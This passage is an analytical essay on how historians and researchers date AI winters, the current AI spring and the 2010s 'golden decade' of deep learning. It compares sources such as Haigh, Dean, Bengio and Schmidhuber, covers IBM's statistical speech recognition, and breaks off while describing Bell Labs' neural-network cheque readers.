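# The 2010s as a "golden decade" of AI, and when the current AI spring began

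## What is being dated: winters, springs and the "golden decade"

Artificial intelligence (AI) is, roughly as the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) defines it, the part of computer science in which researchers try to build systems with abilities associated with human intelligence, such as understanding language, learning, reasoning and solving problems. Funding for AI and interest in it have risen and fallen since the 1950s. An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and interest after disappointed expectations. An AI spring is the renewal of progress and interest that follows a winter, and one is still under way in 2026. An AI boom is a period of heavy investment and publicity within a spring, and may begin years after the spring does.

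Many accounts start the current spring in 2012, when an image-recognition program called AlexNet won a contest by a wide margin, and treat the years around it as a distinct period. The computer scientist Jeffrey Dean called the years from about 2011 to 2021 a "golden decade" of deep learning. Others date the revival to the 1990s, 2000, 2005 or 2010, or think the real change came only after 2020. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it is about periodisation (dividing history into named periods with start and end dates) and what counts as a "start".

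### Rules, learning and networks

From the 1960s to the 1980s, most leading AI researchers wrote their programs as explicit rules. A typical example is Mycin, a Stanford program for diagnosing blood infections. Its builders interviewed medical experts and turned what they heard into rules, so all of the program's medical knowledge came from people. They ran the rules on test cases, traced each mistake back through the chain of rules that had produced it, and asked the experts what to change.

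Machine learning programs improve at a task by fitting data instead of following hand-written rules. In the 1970s a group at IBM applied machine learning to speech recognition. The group used a huge collection of English text to calculate how likely each word was to follow another, and its system used those probabilities to guess which word a speaker had just said. Much of the text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust suits. By 1984 the system could handle a vocabulary of five thousand words, though each sentence took a mainframe all night to process.

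A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units joined by weights, which are adjusted during training to fit data. Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron of the late 1950s had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. Training strengthened some weights and weakened others to make the outputs fit the sample images better. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that a single layer of weights severely limits the patterns such a machine can recognise. Extra layers remove the limit but make it harder to work out which weights to change, and by how much, when the output is wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams demonstrated back-propagation, which works backwards from the error to calculate a correction for every weight. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers.

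### The standard story

Histories of AI usually begin in 1955, when John McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They based the proposal on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They got $7,500, and the workshop met in 1956. From 1962 ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (later DARPA), gave far larger sums to a few laboratories with hardly any conditions. The National Research Council calls this period a golden age, so the 2010s are not the first years of AI to be called golden. Expectations were enormous. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to take over every human function in an organisation.

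An official American report ended most funding for machine translation in 1966, and in 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill published a damning survey of British AI. An essay in Technology's Stories recounts that ARPA also began to cut its AI funding once it was clear that the pioneers could not keep their promises. The usual accounts date this first AI winter from about 1974 to 1980.

The 1980s brought a boom in expert systems, programs like Mycin that apply a specialist's knowledge as rules. The computer maker DEC claimed that one such system and a companion saved it more than $40 million a year. Fear of a Japanese government computing project led the United States and Europe to increase funding, and DARPA launched a large program of its own in 1983. But customers found that they needed experts to maintain the software, which was meant to replace them. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff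 maintaining its systems, and few companies could afford that. The market collapsed, research funding shrank, and a second AI winter began.

Writers still tell the story this way, for example in *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026), but they agree much less about how it ends. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, traces the present "AI summer" to achievements of the 1990s and lists among them IBM's question-answering system Watson, which won a television quiz in 2011. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) places the summer in the 2020s.

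### Where the phrase came from

The term "AI winter" goes back at least to a panel discussion at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), during the expert-systems boom. The transcript appeared as McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues' *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985). Drew McDermott of Yale opened by describing a worst case five years off, in which DARPA's program fails, the Japanese government gives up, every startup goes under, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He thought this scenario unlikely. He said some people already called it the "AI Winter", a play on nuclear winter, so the phrase was in use before the panel.

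Roger Schank, also of Yale, described how AI might lose government funding. Large companies were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had barely studied the subject. He expected the groups to disappoint and the companies' presidents to complain to Defense Department officials who ranked above the people running AI funding. Ron Ohlander of DARPA was calmer and expected government money to continue. One of the milder outcomes he described was a return to the conditions of four or five years earlier, which suggests that not everyone in the room remembered 1979 as a catastrophe.

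### Did the first winter happen?

The historian Thomas Haigh thinks there was no AI winter in the 1970s. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), a column for the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, he looked for signs that the AI community shrank in that decade and found that it grew. SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society, the ACM, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, near the end of the supposed winter, it had 3,500. Membership grew about 23% a year between 1973 and 1978, compared with 19% in the four years before Lighthill's report. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so the general expansion of the computing profession does not explain SIGART's growth. Google's counts of phrases in printed books also show that mentions of "artificial intelligence" stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s,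 the supposed golden age, and then rose steadily from 1970 to 1980.

Haigh argues that people came to remember a winter because the cuts fell on a few famous laboratories, whose members went on to give the keynotes and write the memoirs. According to TWiT's *Why "Artificial Intelligence" Is Mostly a Marketing Term*, a summary of a later interview, Haigh traces the use of "winter" for the 1970s largely to accounts by MIT insiders in the 1990s.

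The funding cuts were real. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) describes Lighthill's report as "seismic" in Britain, where money for basic AI research quickly disappeared. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the research council that commissioned the report gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, so his verdict was not quite that of a neutral outsider. The damage lasted at Edinburgh, the laboratory most harmed by the report, where two reviewers were still recommending a "significant upgrading" of staff and facilities in 1982. In the United States, Congress barred ARPA in 1973 from paying for work without a direct military purpose, and the elite centres lost their easy money as a result.

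Haigh concedes most of this, and the two sides are closer than the column's title suggests. If a winter requires a fall in both funding and interest, the 1970s don't qualify, because funding fell in some places but interest did not. Membership of an interest group is a poor guide to research budgets, and Haigh presents the figures as a first step. But the field's following nearly tripled in five years, so it was not in general retreat. The fairest description is probably "a bad decade for British AI and for a handful of American laboratories".

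In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), Haigh calls the collapse after the 1980s the real AI winter and says it lasted two decades. By 2010, books mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the peak, and the rate was still falling. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, from 1995 to 2010. Haigh's *Between the Booms* (2024) adds that attendance at AI conferences dropped sharply from its 1986 peak, bottomed out around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s.

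There are reasons to doubt these measures. Awards trail research by years, as Haigh points out elsewhere. The drought ended in 2011, when Judea Pearl won the prize for work that had culminated in a 1988 book. Phrase counts track the use of a name rather than the amount of research, and McDermott had foreseen that people would change the name. Specialists in neural networks mostly called their work machine learning. Universities continued to teach AI, and in South Korea publications and funding rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Haigh documents a long slump in money, prestige and use of the words "artificial intelligence", mainly in the English-speaking world, but by Haigh's own account the methods were still advancing.

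The length of this winter matters because the next spring begins when it ends. In 2023, Haigh found that Wikipedia dated the end of the second winter to 1993, but Haigh's own account extends the slump to about 2010. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen collected 16 published drawings of AI's ups and downs, rescaled each from −10 (coldest) to +10 (hottest), and found that the drawings generally show 1995 to 2010 as winter. This is evidence of what people believe, and the people who drew the charts may well have copied one another. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen object to this picture because those years included a busy wave of work on the Semantic Web, a plan to make web pages readable by reasoning programs. They prefer to see AI's history as overlapping cycles, one for each technique. On that view, there may be separate springs for neural networks, software agents and other techniques, rather than a single spring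 with one starting date.

### Two questions, and several meanings of "start"

Arguments about the golden decade often combine two questions, whether the 2010s differ in kind or pace from the years before and after, and when the current spring began. The first requires a boundary at each end of the decade, while the second requires only a starting date, and answering one doesn't settle the other. The spring could have begun in the mid-1990s and sped up around 2012, which would make the 2010s a fast period within a longer recovery. Or it could have begun in 2012 and kept the same pace since, in which case 2020 marked no particular change and the "decade" is just the part of the spring that had passed when someone named it.

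Haigh's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025) draws a strong contrast in kind between the AI of the 2010s and what came before. Disappointment was the main theme of the earlier history, while the tools of the 2010s "exceeded expectations in one application after another". Haigh also tabulates the shift from rules written by people to training on masses of data, and from government funding to private investment. But the table compares the twentieth century with the twenty-first, so it gives no reason to draw a line at 2020 and little reason to draw one at 2012 rather than 2000.

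The start date of the current AI spring depends on the criterion used. Haigh's columns alone contain plausible dates, from 1986 to 2022, for six different criteria.

| Criterion | What counts as the start | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First ideas | Researchers publish the methods that later succeed | Back-propagation paper, 1986 |
| First working products | A company sells something that depends on the methods | Neural networks in bank cheque readers, 1996 |
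| Contest wins | The methods beat all rivals in a public test | AlexNet, 2012 |
| Growth of inputs | Researchers, data or computing power begin to increase faster | AI conference attendance turns up after about 1999 |
| Money and attention | Investors and the press come back | The investment rush after 2012 |
| Public use | Large numbers of people knowingly use AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 |

The date depends almost as much on the choice of example as on the choice of row. Someone who counts Apple's voice assistant Siri as public use gets 2011 instead of 2022, and someone who counts the dictation software of the late 1990s gets an earlier date still. Funding can also return more than once. Senator, in *Implications for AI Research*, credits the present boom mostly to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which makes the boom much more recent than the start of the spring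 by most datings.

The word "start" is itself ambiguous. It can mean a cause, which makes 1986 a serious candidate because of back-propagation, even though the method needed far more data and computing power than most people had at the time. It can mean the date after which some measured quantity grows faster, which statisticians call a breakpoint. Finding a breakpoint requires a series measured in the same way before and after it. "Start" can also mean the time when people noticed the change.

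The last of these, the date of recognition, is easy to mistake for a change of slope. Suppose a program gets twice as good every year, but nobody outside the laboratory cares until it is a thousand times better than it was at the start. After about ten years, the newspapers report a breakthrough. The rate of improvement never changed, so there is no breakpoint to find, and the newspapers' date marks only when people noticed the progress.

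Even experts can be slow to recognise an AI spring. In May 2011, some of the founders of AI and cognitive science met at MIT and harshly criticised the field's progress over the previous few decades, as MIT Technology Review's *Unthinking Machines* (2011) reported. Minsky asked why there were no robots to repair Japan's damaged reactors. Two years earlier, Haigh recounts, Hinton and two graduate students had spent a few months at Microsoft applying neural networks to speech, and had matched a recogniser that a corporate giant had spent over ten years developing. AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, the year after the MIT meeting.

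## How participants, textbooks and historians date the revival

Writers date the start of the AI revival anywhere from 1990 to 2022, though they mostly describe the same events and often name the same causes. Their dates differ because they count different things as the start, and because many of them were working on one part of the field at the time.

### 2005, 2008 or 2010

Dean (2022), in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, attributes the revival to computing power. As an undergraduate in 1990, he wrote a thesis on training one neural network with many processors at once. He was convinced that using 64 processors instead of one would let networks solve more interesting problems, but he now thinks they needed about a million times the computing power of 1990. Networks of that time did well on toy problems but not on real ones, and they fell out of favour. Dean estimates that computers became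 powerful enough from about 2008 and that a decade of "remarkable progress" began around 2011.

Dean credits the million-fold gain to Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, but this explains only a small part of the gain by 2008. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the 18 years from 1990 contain 12 doublings, a factor of only about 4,000. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which Dean's essay also discusses, explain most of the difference. These chips were designed for drawing images but also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. In 2008 Rajat Raina and colleagues ran some learning algorithms up to 72.6 times faster on a GPU than on the best ordinary processor. Multiplying this speedup by the gain from Moore's law gives about 300,000. In the early 2010s Google also began to spread a single network over many machines. So the million-fold gain probably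 arrived over several years, partly because researchers looked for ways to get more computing power.

Dean's golden decade ends in 2021 simply because that is when he wrote the essay. He doesn't say that the decade was over or that he expected slower progress afterwards. Most of the essay surveys chips, software tools and applications, and it hardly compares the 2010s with any other decade. The nearest it comes is a comparison of brain mapping. In the 1970s researchers took about ten years to map some 300 neurons in a worm, while in 2020 researchers used machine learning to study a map of a fly's brain, which has 100,000 neurons. That is a huge difference, but it covers half a century. The essay is good evidence that an insider found the 2010s exceptional, but it tells us almost nothing about whether the 2020s would be different.

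Dean also told the story on Google's blog in 2021, with some different numbers. Dean and Croak's *A decade in deep learning, and what's next* mentions 32 processors for the thesis and puts the arrival of enough computing power for deep learning a decade after 2001, in about 2011 instead of 2008. These slips are small, but they suggest that a participant's "about 2008" could easily be off by three years. The post also gives a much earlier date for working products, since Google was using a simpler kind of machine learning in 2001 to detect spam and suggest spellings.

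Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, dates the revival to 2005. In Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* (2016), he writes that AI's outlook "changed spectacularly" from that year. Interest in neural networks was then at its lowest in decades, and the few people working on them struggled to publish papers or recruit graduate students. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) sponsored a program under Hinton for a small group that still believed in them, including Bengio. In 2006 the group found a way to train deeper networks one layer at a time. In 2011 it found a better method, which changed the calculation inside each unit and added random noise during training. Bengio says GPUs made training about ten times faster, and large sets of labelled examples also helped. The first products, for understanding speech, came out in 2012.

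Bengio therefore places both the bottom of the slump and the start of the recovery in 2005. He dates the recovery from when a few researchers began to make progress on a problem that most of their colleagues thought hopeless. Hardly anyone outside the program could have noticed an AI spring that year.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Melanie Mitchell (2021) of the Santa Fe Institute uses two dates. She describes a "meteoric rise" of machine learning in the 1990s and 2000s, when its practitioners kept their distance from AI because the field had a bad name. When Mitchell finished her PhD in 1990, she was told to leave the term "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. Deep learning received little attention until around 2010, when data from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods let it handle much larger problems. The term "AI" started to appear everywhere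 again only after that.

Mitchell's version is more useful than a single date because it separates the recovery of AI research from the recovery of the name "AI". Like Dean, she was writing in 2021, but she drew a much less cheerful lesson from the same decade and expected the cycle of springs and winters to continue.

### Earlier and later dates

*Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (Andreu Perez, Deligianni and colleagues, 2018), a white paper for a British network of robotics researchers, dates the start of AI's "third spring" to 2000. It credits the success of the internet and the growth of "Big Data". Its timeline lists a second winter from 1987 to 1993 and a period "in the background" from 1997 to 2000, but leaves out the years between 1993 and 1997. Elsewhere, however, the paper describes a new wave of successful applications in the late 1990s, including trains and household appliances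 that ran on fuzzy logic, a way of reasoning with degrees of truth.

Andreu Perez and colleagues also date a renaissance of neural networks from 2000, which is probably too early. Bengio remembers the mid-2000s as the low point, and Dean puts the resurgence at about 2008. The web was producing far more data by 2000, but neural networks took most of a decade to benefit.

The textbook *Learning to Play* traces the present AI summer to achievements of the 1990s. Its author, Aske Plaat, who works on game-playing programs, also writes that interest in AI has been high since 2000 thanks to successes in search, vision, speech and robotics, but he attributes much of the current interest to the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012. In computer games, he dates major changes to 2006, when a method that samples possible continuations of a game at random overturned decades of practice, and to 2013,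 when neural networks that learned to play Atari games changed practice again. Plaat signed the preface in April 2020, so the AI summer he describes began well before ChatGPT.

Others, like Senator, date the revival from ChatGPT or the language models behind it. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen write that ChatGPT "reignited" enthusiasm for AI and describe the 2020s as an "unprecedented summer". These dates are reasonable for a boom but too late for the spring, because the enthusiasm of the 2010s was already obvious at the time. A retrospective by The Next Web declared that "AI defined the 2010s", though it placed the golden age itself in the future, describing the field as "on the cusp of the golden age of AI".

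### Schmidhuber's case for 1990–91

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, argues that his group at the Technical University of Munich published many of the basic ideas of modern deep learning within twelve months in 1990 and 1991, which he calls the group's "Miraculous Year". One idea was to train two networks against each other, which people later used to make deepfakes. Another was distillation, in which one network learns by imitating another. A third was pre-training, in which networks learn to predict their input before they learn a particular task.

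The pre-training system was a stack of networks. Each one tried to predict the next item in a sequence and passed up only the items it failed to predict, so the higher networks had fewer items to process. Schmidhuber reports that by 1993 the method could solve tasks requiring more than 1,000 successive stages of computation, while most research was limited to networks with fewer than ten. His student Sepp Hochreiter had meanwhile worked out that deep networks were hard to train because the error signal tends to shrink or grow out of control as back-propagation carries it from layer to layer.

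Schmidhuber's boldest claim is that he described a close equivalent of the Transformer, the 2017 network design used in ChatGPT, in 1991. In his 1991 system, one network learned to change the weights of another while it ran. He argues that this is formally equivalent, apart from normalisation, to the "linear" Transformer, a variant that handles long inputs more efficiently. If he is right, the 1991 system is very close to that variant but less close to the standard Transformer, which includes extra operations. How much credit the system deserves depends on how important those operations are to the invention.

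Schmidhuber dates the first publication of the ideas to 1990–91, but he doesn't say that an AI spring began then. He says that few people were interested and that the ideas had to wait for faster computers. He estimates that affordable computers were about 1,000 times faster in 2005 than in the early 1990s. That fits a doubling every 18 months and is another reason to doubt that Moore's law alone gave Dean a factor of a million by 2008. Schmidhuber says the large technology companies were using his group's methods on a massive scale by the mid-2010s. His date for the ideas is therefore compatible with a revival 15 or 20 years later.

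Much of the quarrel is about what deserves credit. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on deep learning, told Analytics India Magazine that the difficult part is often turning ideas into things that work. He accused Schmidhuber of wanting to give whoever has "the germ of an idea" credit for everything that follows. Schmidhuber replied, according to the magazine, that the dates on publications and patents settle who came first, and that Einstein did not build GPS. He also wrote *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning*, a point-by-point critique of the official justification for the award and of the lecture the ACM published in 2021.

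Hinton concedes more than LeCun does. In a reply quoted by Synced (2020), he accepts that people in other fields invented back-propagation long before Rumelhart did so independently. He says that he and his colleagues didn't know this history when they first published. He claims instead to have shown clearly that back-propagation could learn interesting internal representations, and says this made the method popular.

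If the earliest publication marks the start, however, 1990 is much too late. Schmidhuber himself credits Ivakhnenko and Lapa with the first working learning algorithms for deep networks, in 1965, and Seppo Linnainmaa with modern back-propagation, in 1970. That rule would put the start of the current spring before the first AI winter. LeCun's emphasis on making things work is also hard to turn into a date, because people will disagree about how well something has to work, and a cheque reader, a contest winner and ChatGPT would each meet some standard.

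The table lists the main datings by what each writer takes to have started.

| Date | Who gives it | What started | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–91 | Schmidhuber | Basic ideas of modern deep learning | Publication dates of his group's work |
| 1990s | *Learning to Play* | Achievements that heralded the present summer | Chess program Deep Blue, deep learning and, out of place, Watson |
| 1990s and 2000s | Mitchell | The rise of machine learning under its own name | Statistical methods for specific tasks |
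| 2000 | Andreu Perez and colleagues | A "third spring" | The internet and Big Data |
| 2005 | Bengio in Scientific American | A change in AI's outlook | The CIFAR program and the training method of 2006 |
| About 2008 | Dean | The resurgence of neural networks | Enough computing power |
| About 2010 | Mitchell | Deep learning's rise to dominance | Web data, parallel chips and better training |
| About 2010 | Haigh | The end of a two-decade winter | Mentions in books, and prizes |
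| About 2011 | Dean | The golden decade | Hardware, software tools, papers and applications |
| 2012 | *Learning to Play* | Much of the current interest in AI | The image-recognition breakthrough |
| 2020s | Pitkäranta and Hyvönen | An "unprecedented summer" | Deep learning, with ChatGPT reviving enthusiasm |

### What sixteen drawings can tell us

Pitkäranta and Hyvönen combined 16 drawings from peer-reviewed papers, technical blogs and presentations, and their result shows a winter from 1995 to 2010. This may not average out the bias of individual writers well, because they rescaled every drawing to the same +10 and −10. A mild dip in one drawing can therefore count for as much as a total collapse in another.

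The scale also makes the past look colder after a boom. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI activity peaks at 5 in the 1980s, falls to 1 in the early 1990s, climbs to 3 by 2005 and reaches 100 in 2022. A chart that stops in 2006 puts 2005 at 0, halfway between the coldest and hottest points. A chart that runs to 2023 puts 2005 at −9.6. Someone sketching by hand won't follow the formula so strictly, but still has to fit a huge recent peak on the page. Fifteen of the 16 drawings date from 2017 or later. The other dates from 2003, so it couldn't reflect the rest of the supposed winter.

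Software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, went through a boom and a disappointment during the "winter", but none of the drawings shows this. In 1996 the researcher Nwana warned that an information-based organisation that failed to invest in agents "may be committing commercial hara-kiri". Three years later Nwana and a co-author admitted that expectations had been too high. Work on the Semantic Web followed from 2001, but the ACM puts it under information systems in its official classification of computing research, so anyone who counts AI research by that scheme will miss most of it.

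Pitkäranta and Hyvönen have a point, though Hyvönen is a Semantic Web researcher and has some interest in people remembering it. They also admit that the vision later faded into obscurity. A busy decade for one technique doesn't make a spring for AI as a whole, but it does show that the drawings are a poor guide to how much work was going on.

### Why the dates follow the authors

Many of these writers date the revival from their own work. Bengio picks the year his research program began to get results, Schmidhuber picks his laboratory's most productive period, and Dean begins with his thesis. This may reflect familiarity rather than vanity, since people know most about what they saw, and researchers are bound to remember when their subject revived after years of neglect.

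Participants can honestly describe the same years very differently. Bengio writes in Scientific American that research on recurrent networks, which process sequences such as speech, had a lull in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Schmidhuber lists a string of advances in recurrent networks that his own group made during those years, including the design that major companies later adopted and its first successful use on speech. Both are probably right, because Schmidhuber's group kept working on the subject after most researchers had left it.

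Writers who were not involved face a different problem, since choosing milestones also means choosing whom to credit. Dettmers (2017), in *credit assignment deep learning*, recalls writing a short history of deep learning for the chip maker Nvidia as a master's student in Lugano. He picked the milestones he thought had the largest impact, and found that he had inadvertently assigned credit to the researchers behind them. What followed nearly ended his studies, and he took two years to recover. Because the subject is so contentious, people writing short histories might understandably prefer the milestones that everyone else already used.

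Some of the agreement between histories is probably copying, so five histories that all give 1993 may rest on one person's judgement. Andreu Perez and colleagues end the second winter in 1993, the year Haigh found on Wikipedia, but they name no event of that year that ended it. Their timeline also has a gap from 1993 to 1997, which would be easy to explain if they had combined more than one earlier timeline, though this is a guess.

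Hindsight also affects which ideas count as beginnings. Schmidhuber has revised his essay repeatedly since 2019. The 2026 version connects his pre-training method with the P in ChatGPT, which didn't exist when he posted the first version. It also describes distillation as key to DeepSeek, a Chinese model whose success shook stock markets in January 2025. The 1991 research hasn't changed, but it seems more important whenever someone succeeds with something similar. His list for 1990 also includes the Neural Heat Exchanger, a way to train deep networks without back-propagation, in which inputs enter at one end and the correct answers at the other. Few people would start a history of modern AI with it, but many would if it had become the standard way to train networks.

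### Where the accounts agree

The disagreements are narrower than the range from 1990 to 2022 suggests. Dean, Bengio and Mitchell all describe neural networks as marginal before the revival, and Schmidhuber says that few people were interested in his work when he published it. These participants and Mitchell give dates between 2005 and 2012 for the return of neural networks. Schmidhuber's account fits this range, since he reports that industry became very interested in his group's networks after their results of 2009 to 2011. He has spent years disputing the credit given to Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, so he had no reason to adjust his dates to match theirs.

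They also agree that faster computers were essential. Dean makes computing power the main cause, Bengio and Mitchell list it alongside data and better training methods, and Schmidhuber says that his ideas had to wait for it. Their agreement on this is stronger evidence than agreement on a year, because it comes from people who would like the credit to go to ideas.

Several of the same sources also date useful machine learning to well before 2005. Mitchell describes its rise through the 1990s, Plaat sees strong interest in AI from 2000, and Dean recalls it working in Google's products in 2001. If the spring is dated from machine learning in general rather than from deep learning, it began perhaps ten years earlier.

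There is no comparable agreement about when the golden decade ended, because nobody cited here argues for an end date. Dean's account stops in 2021 because that was the present when he was writing.

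## What the 1990s and 2000s contributed

Mitchell and Plaat both see a revival of AI in the 1990s, well before neural networks returned. Documents from the time support this view for speech and language, where researchers replaced hand-written rules with methods based on probability and data between the late 1980s and about 2000. This change is the core of the "statistical turn" in AI. Neural networks were used to read millions of bank cheques in the 1990s, but most researchers then lost interest in them.

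### How speech recognition became statistics

The statistical turn began at IBM. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that the company wanted to sell computers and worried that customers might one day have all the computing power they needed. Speech recognition was expected to use a lot of it, so IBM set up a speech group in early 1972, which Frederick Jelinek soon took over. ARPA had started its own speech project a year earlier. Most of ARPA's teams relied on hand-written rules and stored templates of sounds, but Jelinek thought the best system came from two graduate students, Jim and Janet Baker, who used statistics as IBM did.

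Jelinek came from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over noisy lines, and his group treated speech as a message of this kind. The speaker has some words W in mind, and the machine receives only a sound signal A. The machine should pick the words that make this product as large as possible:

P(A|W) × P(W)

The first term is the probability that someone saying W would produce the sound A. The second is the probability that someone would say W at all. "Right" and "write" sound the same, so the first term cannot distinguish them, but after the word "turn" the second term is much higher for "right".

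The group used hidden Markov models to calculate the first term. A hidden Markov model represents a word as a chain of states that an observer cannot see. At each step the model stays in its state or moves to another, and it produces a sound, both with certain probabilities. It can stay in the same state for several steps, so it can handle slow speech. IBM's program divided each recording into hundredths of a second and replaced each slice with one of 200 standard sounds. It learned the probabilities from training recordings and could then calculate how well any string of words fitted a new recording.

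For the second term, the group predicted each word from the two words before it. Many ordinary three-word phrases never appeared in the training text, and a count of zero would have ruled them out, so the group combined the three-word counts with counts of pairs and single words. Today's language models also learn to predict the next piece of text, but from a far longer stretch of preceding text. IBM's group coined the term "perplexity" for the difficulty of such predictions. A perplexity of 7 means that prediction is roughly as hard as choosing among seven equally likely words at each step. The artificial language in IBM's first experiments had a perplexity of 7, while the test language in ARPA's project, which ARPA declared a success, had a perplexity of only 2.

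IBM's 1984 system worked only if speakers paused between words and the company had trained it on each speaker's voice. Jelinek remembers it working in almost real time, which is hard to reconcile with Haigh's story of a mainframe that took all night to process each sentence.

In 1987 the group turned to translation, using almost the same formula. They treated a French sentence as a garbled version of an English one and looked for the most probable original. Their training data was the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which were published in both languages. None of the researchers spoke French. When they submitted their first results to a conference in 1988, a reviewer told them that "the crude force of computers is not science". Jelinek calls this a rejection, but the conference's proceedings contain a paper by the group on statistical translation, so either the organisers overruled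 the reviewer or the review was of something else.

*Xiaochang Li, Divination Engines* (Green, 2026), a review of a new history of this work, explains why translation was more controversial than speech recognition. Linguists could dismiss speech recognition as an engineering problem about sound, but translation seemed to require an understanding of meaning, so systems that lacked it shouldn't have worked.

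### How quickly the field changed

Hall, Jurafsky and Manning, in *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, measured the rise of probabilistic models in about 12,500 papers on computational linguistics. Their program found groups of words that tend to occur together, which they labelled as topics, and estimated how much of each year's work belonged to each topic. The rise began around 1988. Of the ten papers from that year that scored highest for probabilistic models and the related topic of classification, six were about speech or came from people who had already published on it, which suggests that speech researchers brought these methods into the field.

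The rest of the field followed quickly. In a column in *Communications of the ACM*, Haigh dates the arrival of statistical parsing in the mainstream to about 1992. Parsing means working out the grammar of a sentence, which is harder than it looks. In "time flies like an arrow" the verb is "flies", but in "fruit flies like a banana" it is "like". A large collection of text was often enough for a program to tell the difference, though researchers had long assumed it would need to know about fruit flies. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, recall that very few papers at the field's main conferences were statistical in 1990, but nearly all were a decade later.

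This happened in the middle of an AI winter, which seems to have helped. Church (2011), in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, writes that money was so short in the early 1990s that the community welcomed any approach with reliable results. He and his allies proposed to put the hardest problems aside and do simpler things well, such as labelling words as nouns or verbs. They also had much more text. A collection of one million words had recently seemed large, but by 1993 many laboratories had hundreds of millions of words.

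To achieve this success, the field dropped other subjects. Hall and colleagues found that work on meaning and understanding declined steeply from 1978 to 2001. Some of the apparent rapid progress in the 1990s therefore came from moving to problems where progress was easier. But the programs were useful, and by the end of the decade ordinary people could buy software that took dictation at normal speaking speed.

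### Shared data and public scores

The statistical turn also changed how researchers judged one another's work. Senior researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered an earlier time of "patient money", when DARPA asked for no particular results and laboratories showed off their work with small demonstrations. In the late 1980s DARPA began to give everyone the same task, data and scoring method. The modern version, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), consists of a problem, a dataset with some examples kept back for testing, a measure of success, and a public ranking. Bill Highleyman had proposed much of this in a 1959 thesis on handwriting, and he shared his data with other researchers by post.

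*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes the approach as partly a response to the charge that the field had favored attractive theories and neglected performance. Jelinek and Charles Wayne of DARPA did much to establish it. In 1987, Jelinek visited DARPA to ask for a large American collection of text, which eventually led to the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania. Church and Mercer (1993) partly credited shared datasets with winning speech researchers over to data-driven methods. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), machine learning developed similar habits when a graduate student, David Aha, put a collection of datasets online.

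Li, whose history Green reviews, thinks that statistical methods won partly because they were the easiest to test. This calls for some caution, since a field that rewards scores will favour methods that score well. But the habit of using common tests mattered a great deal later, because it gave people who believed in neural networks a way to test their claims. Church and Liberman report colleagues' view that the community was slow to appreciate deep networks because it had no way to check whether they were a good idea.

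### Pearl's networks and support-vector machines

Judea Pearl brought probability into AI by another route, the Bayesian network, which was the subject of his 1988 book. Some expert systems attached a level of confidence to their conclusions but calculated it from arbitrary rules. Bayesian networks used real probabilities. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from each thing to the things it directly influences, and a small table of probabilities for each. The program recalculates how likely each thing is as evidence comes in.

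The diagram greatly reduces the number of probabilities needed. Suppose a doctor wants to reason about 20 yes-or-no facts. A full table of every combination needs more than a million probabilities, but if each fact depends directly on at most two others, the diagram needs no more than 80.

Pearl's work made probability respectable in mainstream AI, and a generation of students learned it from the textbook that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published in 1995. But AlexNet and ChatGPT do not descend directly from his work. Pearl wanted human experts to define the relationships, and he has dismissed later machine learning as "just fitting a curve to data".

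Support-vector machines became direct rivals of neural networks. A support-vector machine separates two classes of examples by finding the boundary with the widest possible gap between them. If no straight boundary will do, the method in effect adds measurements calculated from the original ones until a straight boundary works. Training has a single best solution that the computer can find, a guarantee neural networks lack, since two training runs may end with different weights. Church and Liberman write that statistical methods of this type gradually overcame the enthusiasm for neural networks during the 1990s. Support-vector machines still won the ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011, its first two years.

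### Reading cheques

Back-propagation set off the enthusiasm for neural networks in 1986, and the best practical result came from Bell Labs. Researchers there started work on handwritten digits in the mid-1980s, using ZIP codes from the U.S. Postal Service. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues published a network that Karpathy, in *Deep Neural Nets*, describes as the earliest real-world application he knows of for a neural network trained end to end with back-propagation. It had about 1,000 units and learned from 7,291 images, each 16 pixels square. Karpathy thought the paper could almost be a modern one, apart from the small scale of its network and data.

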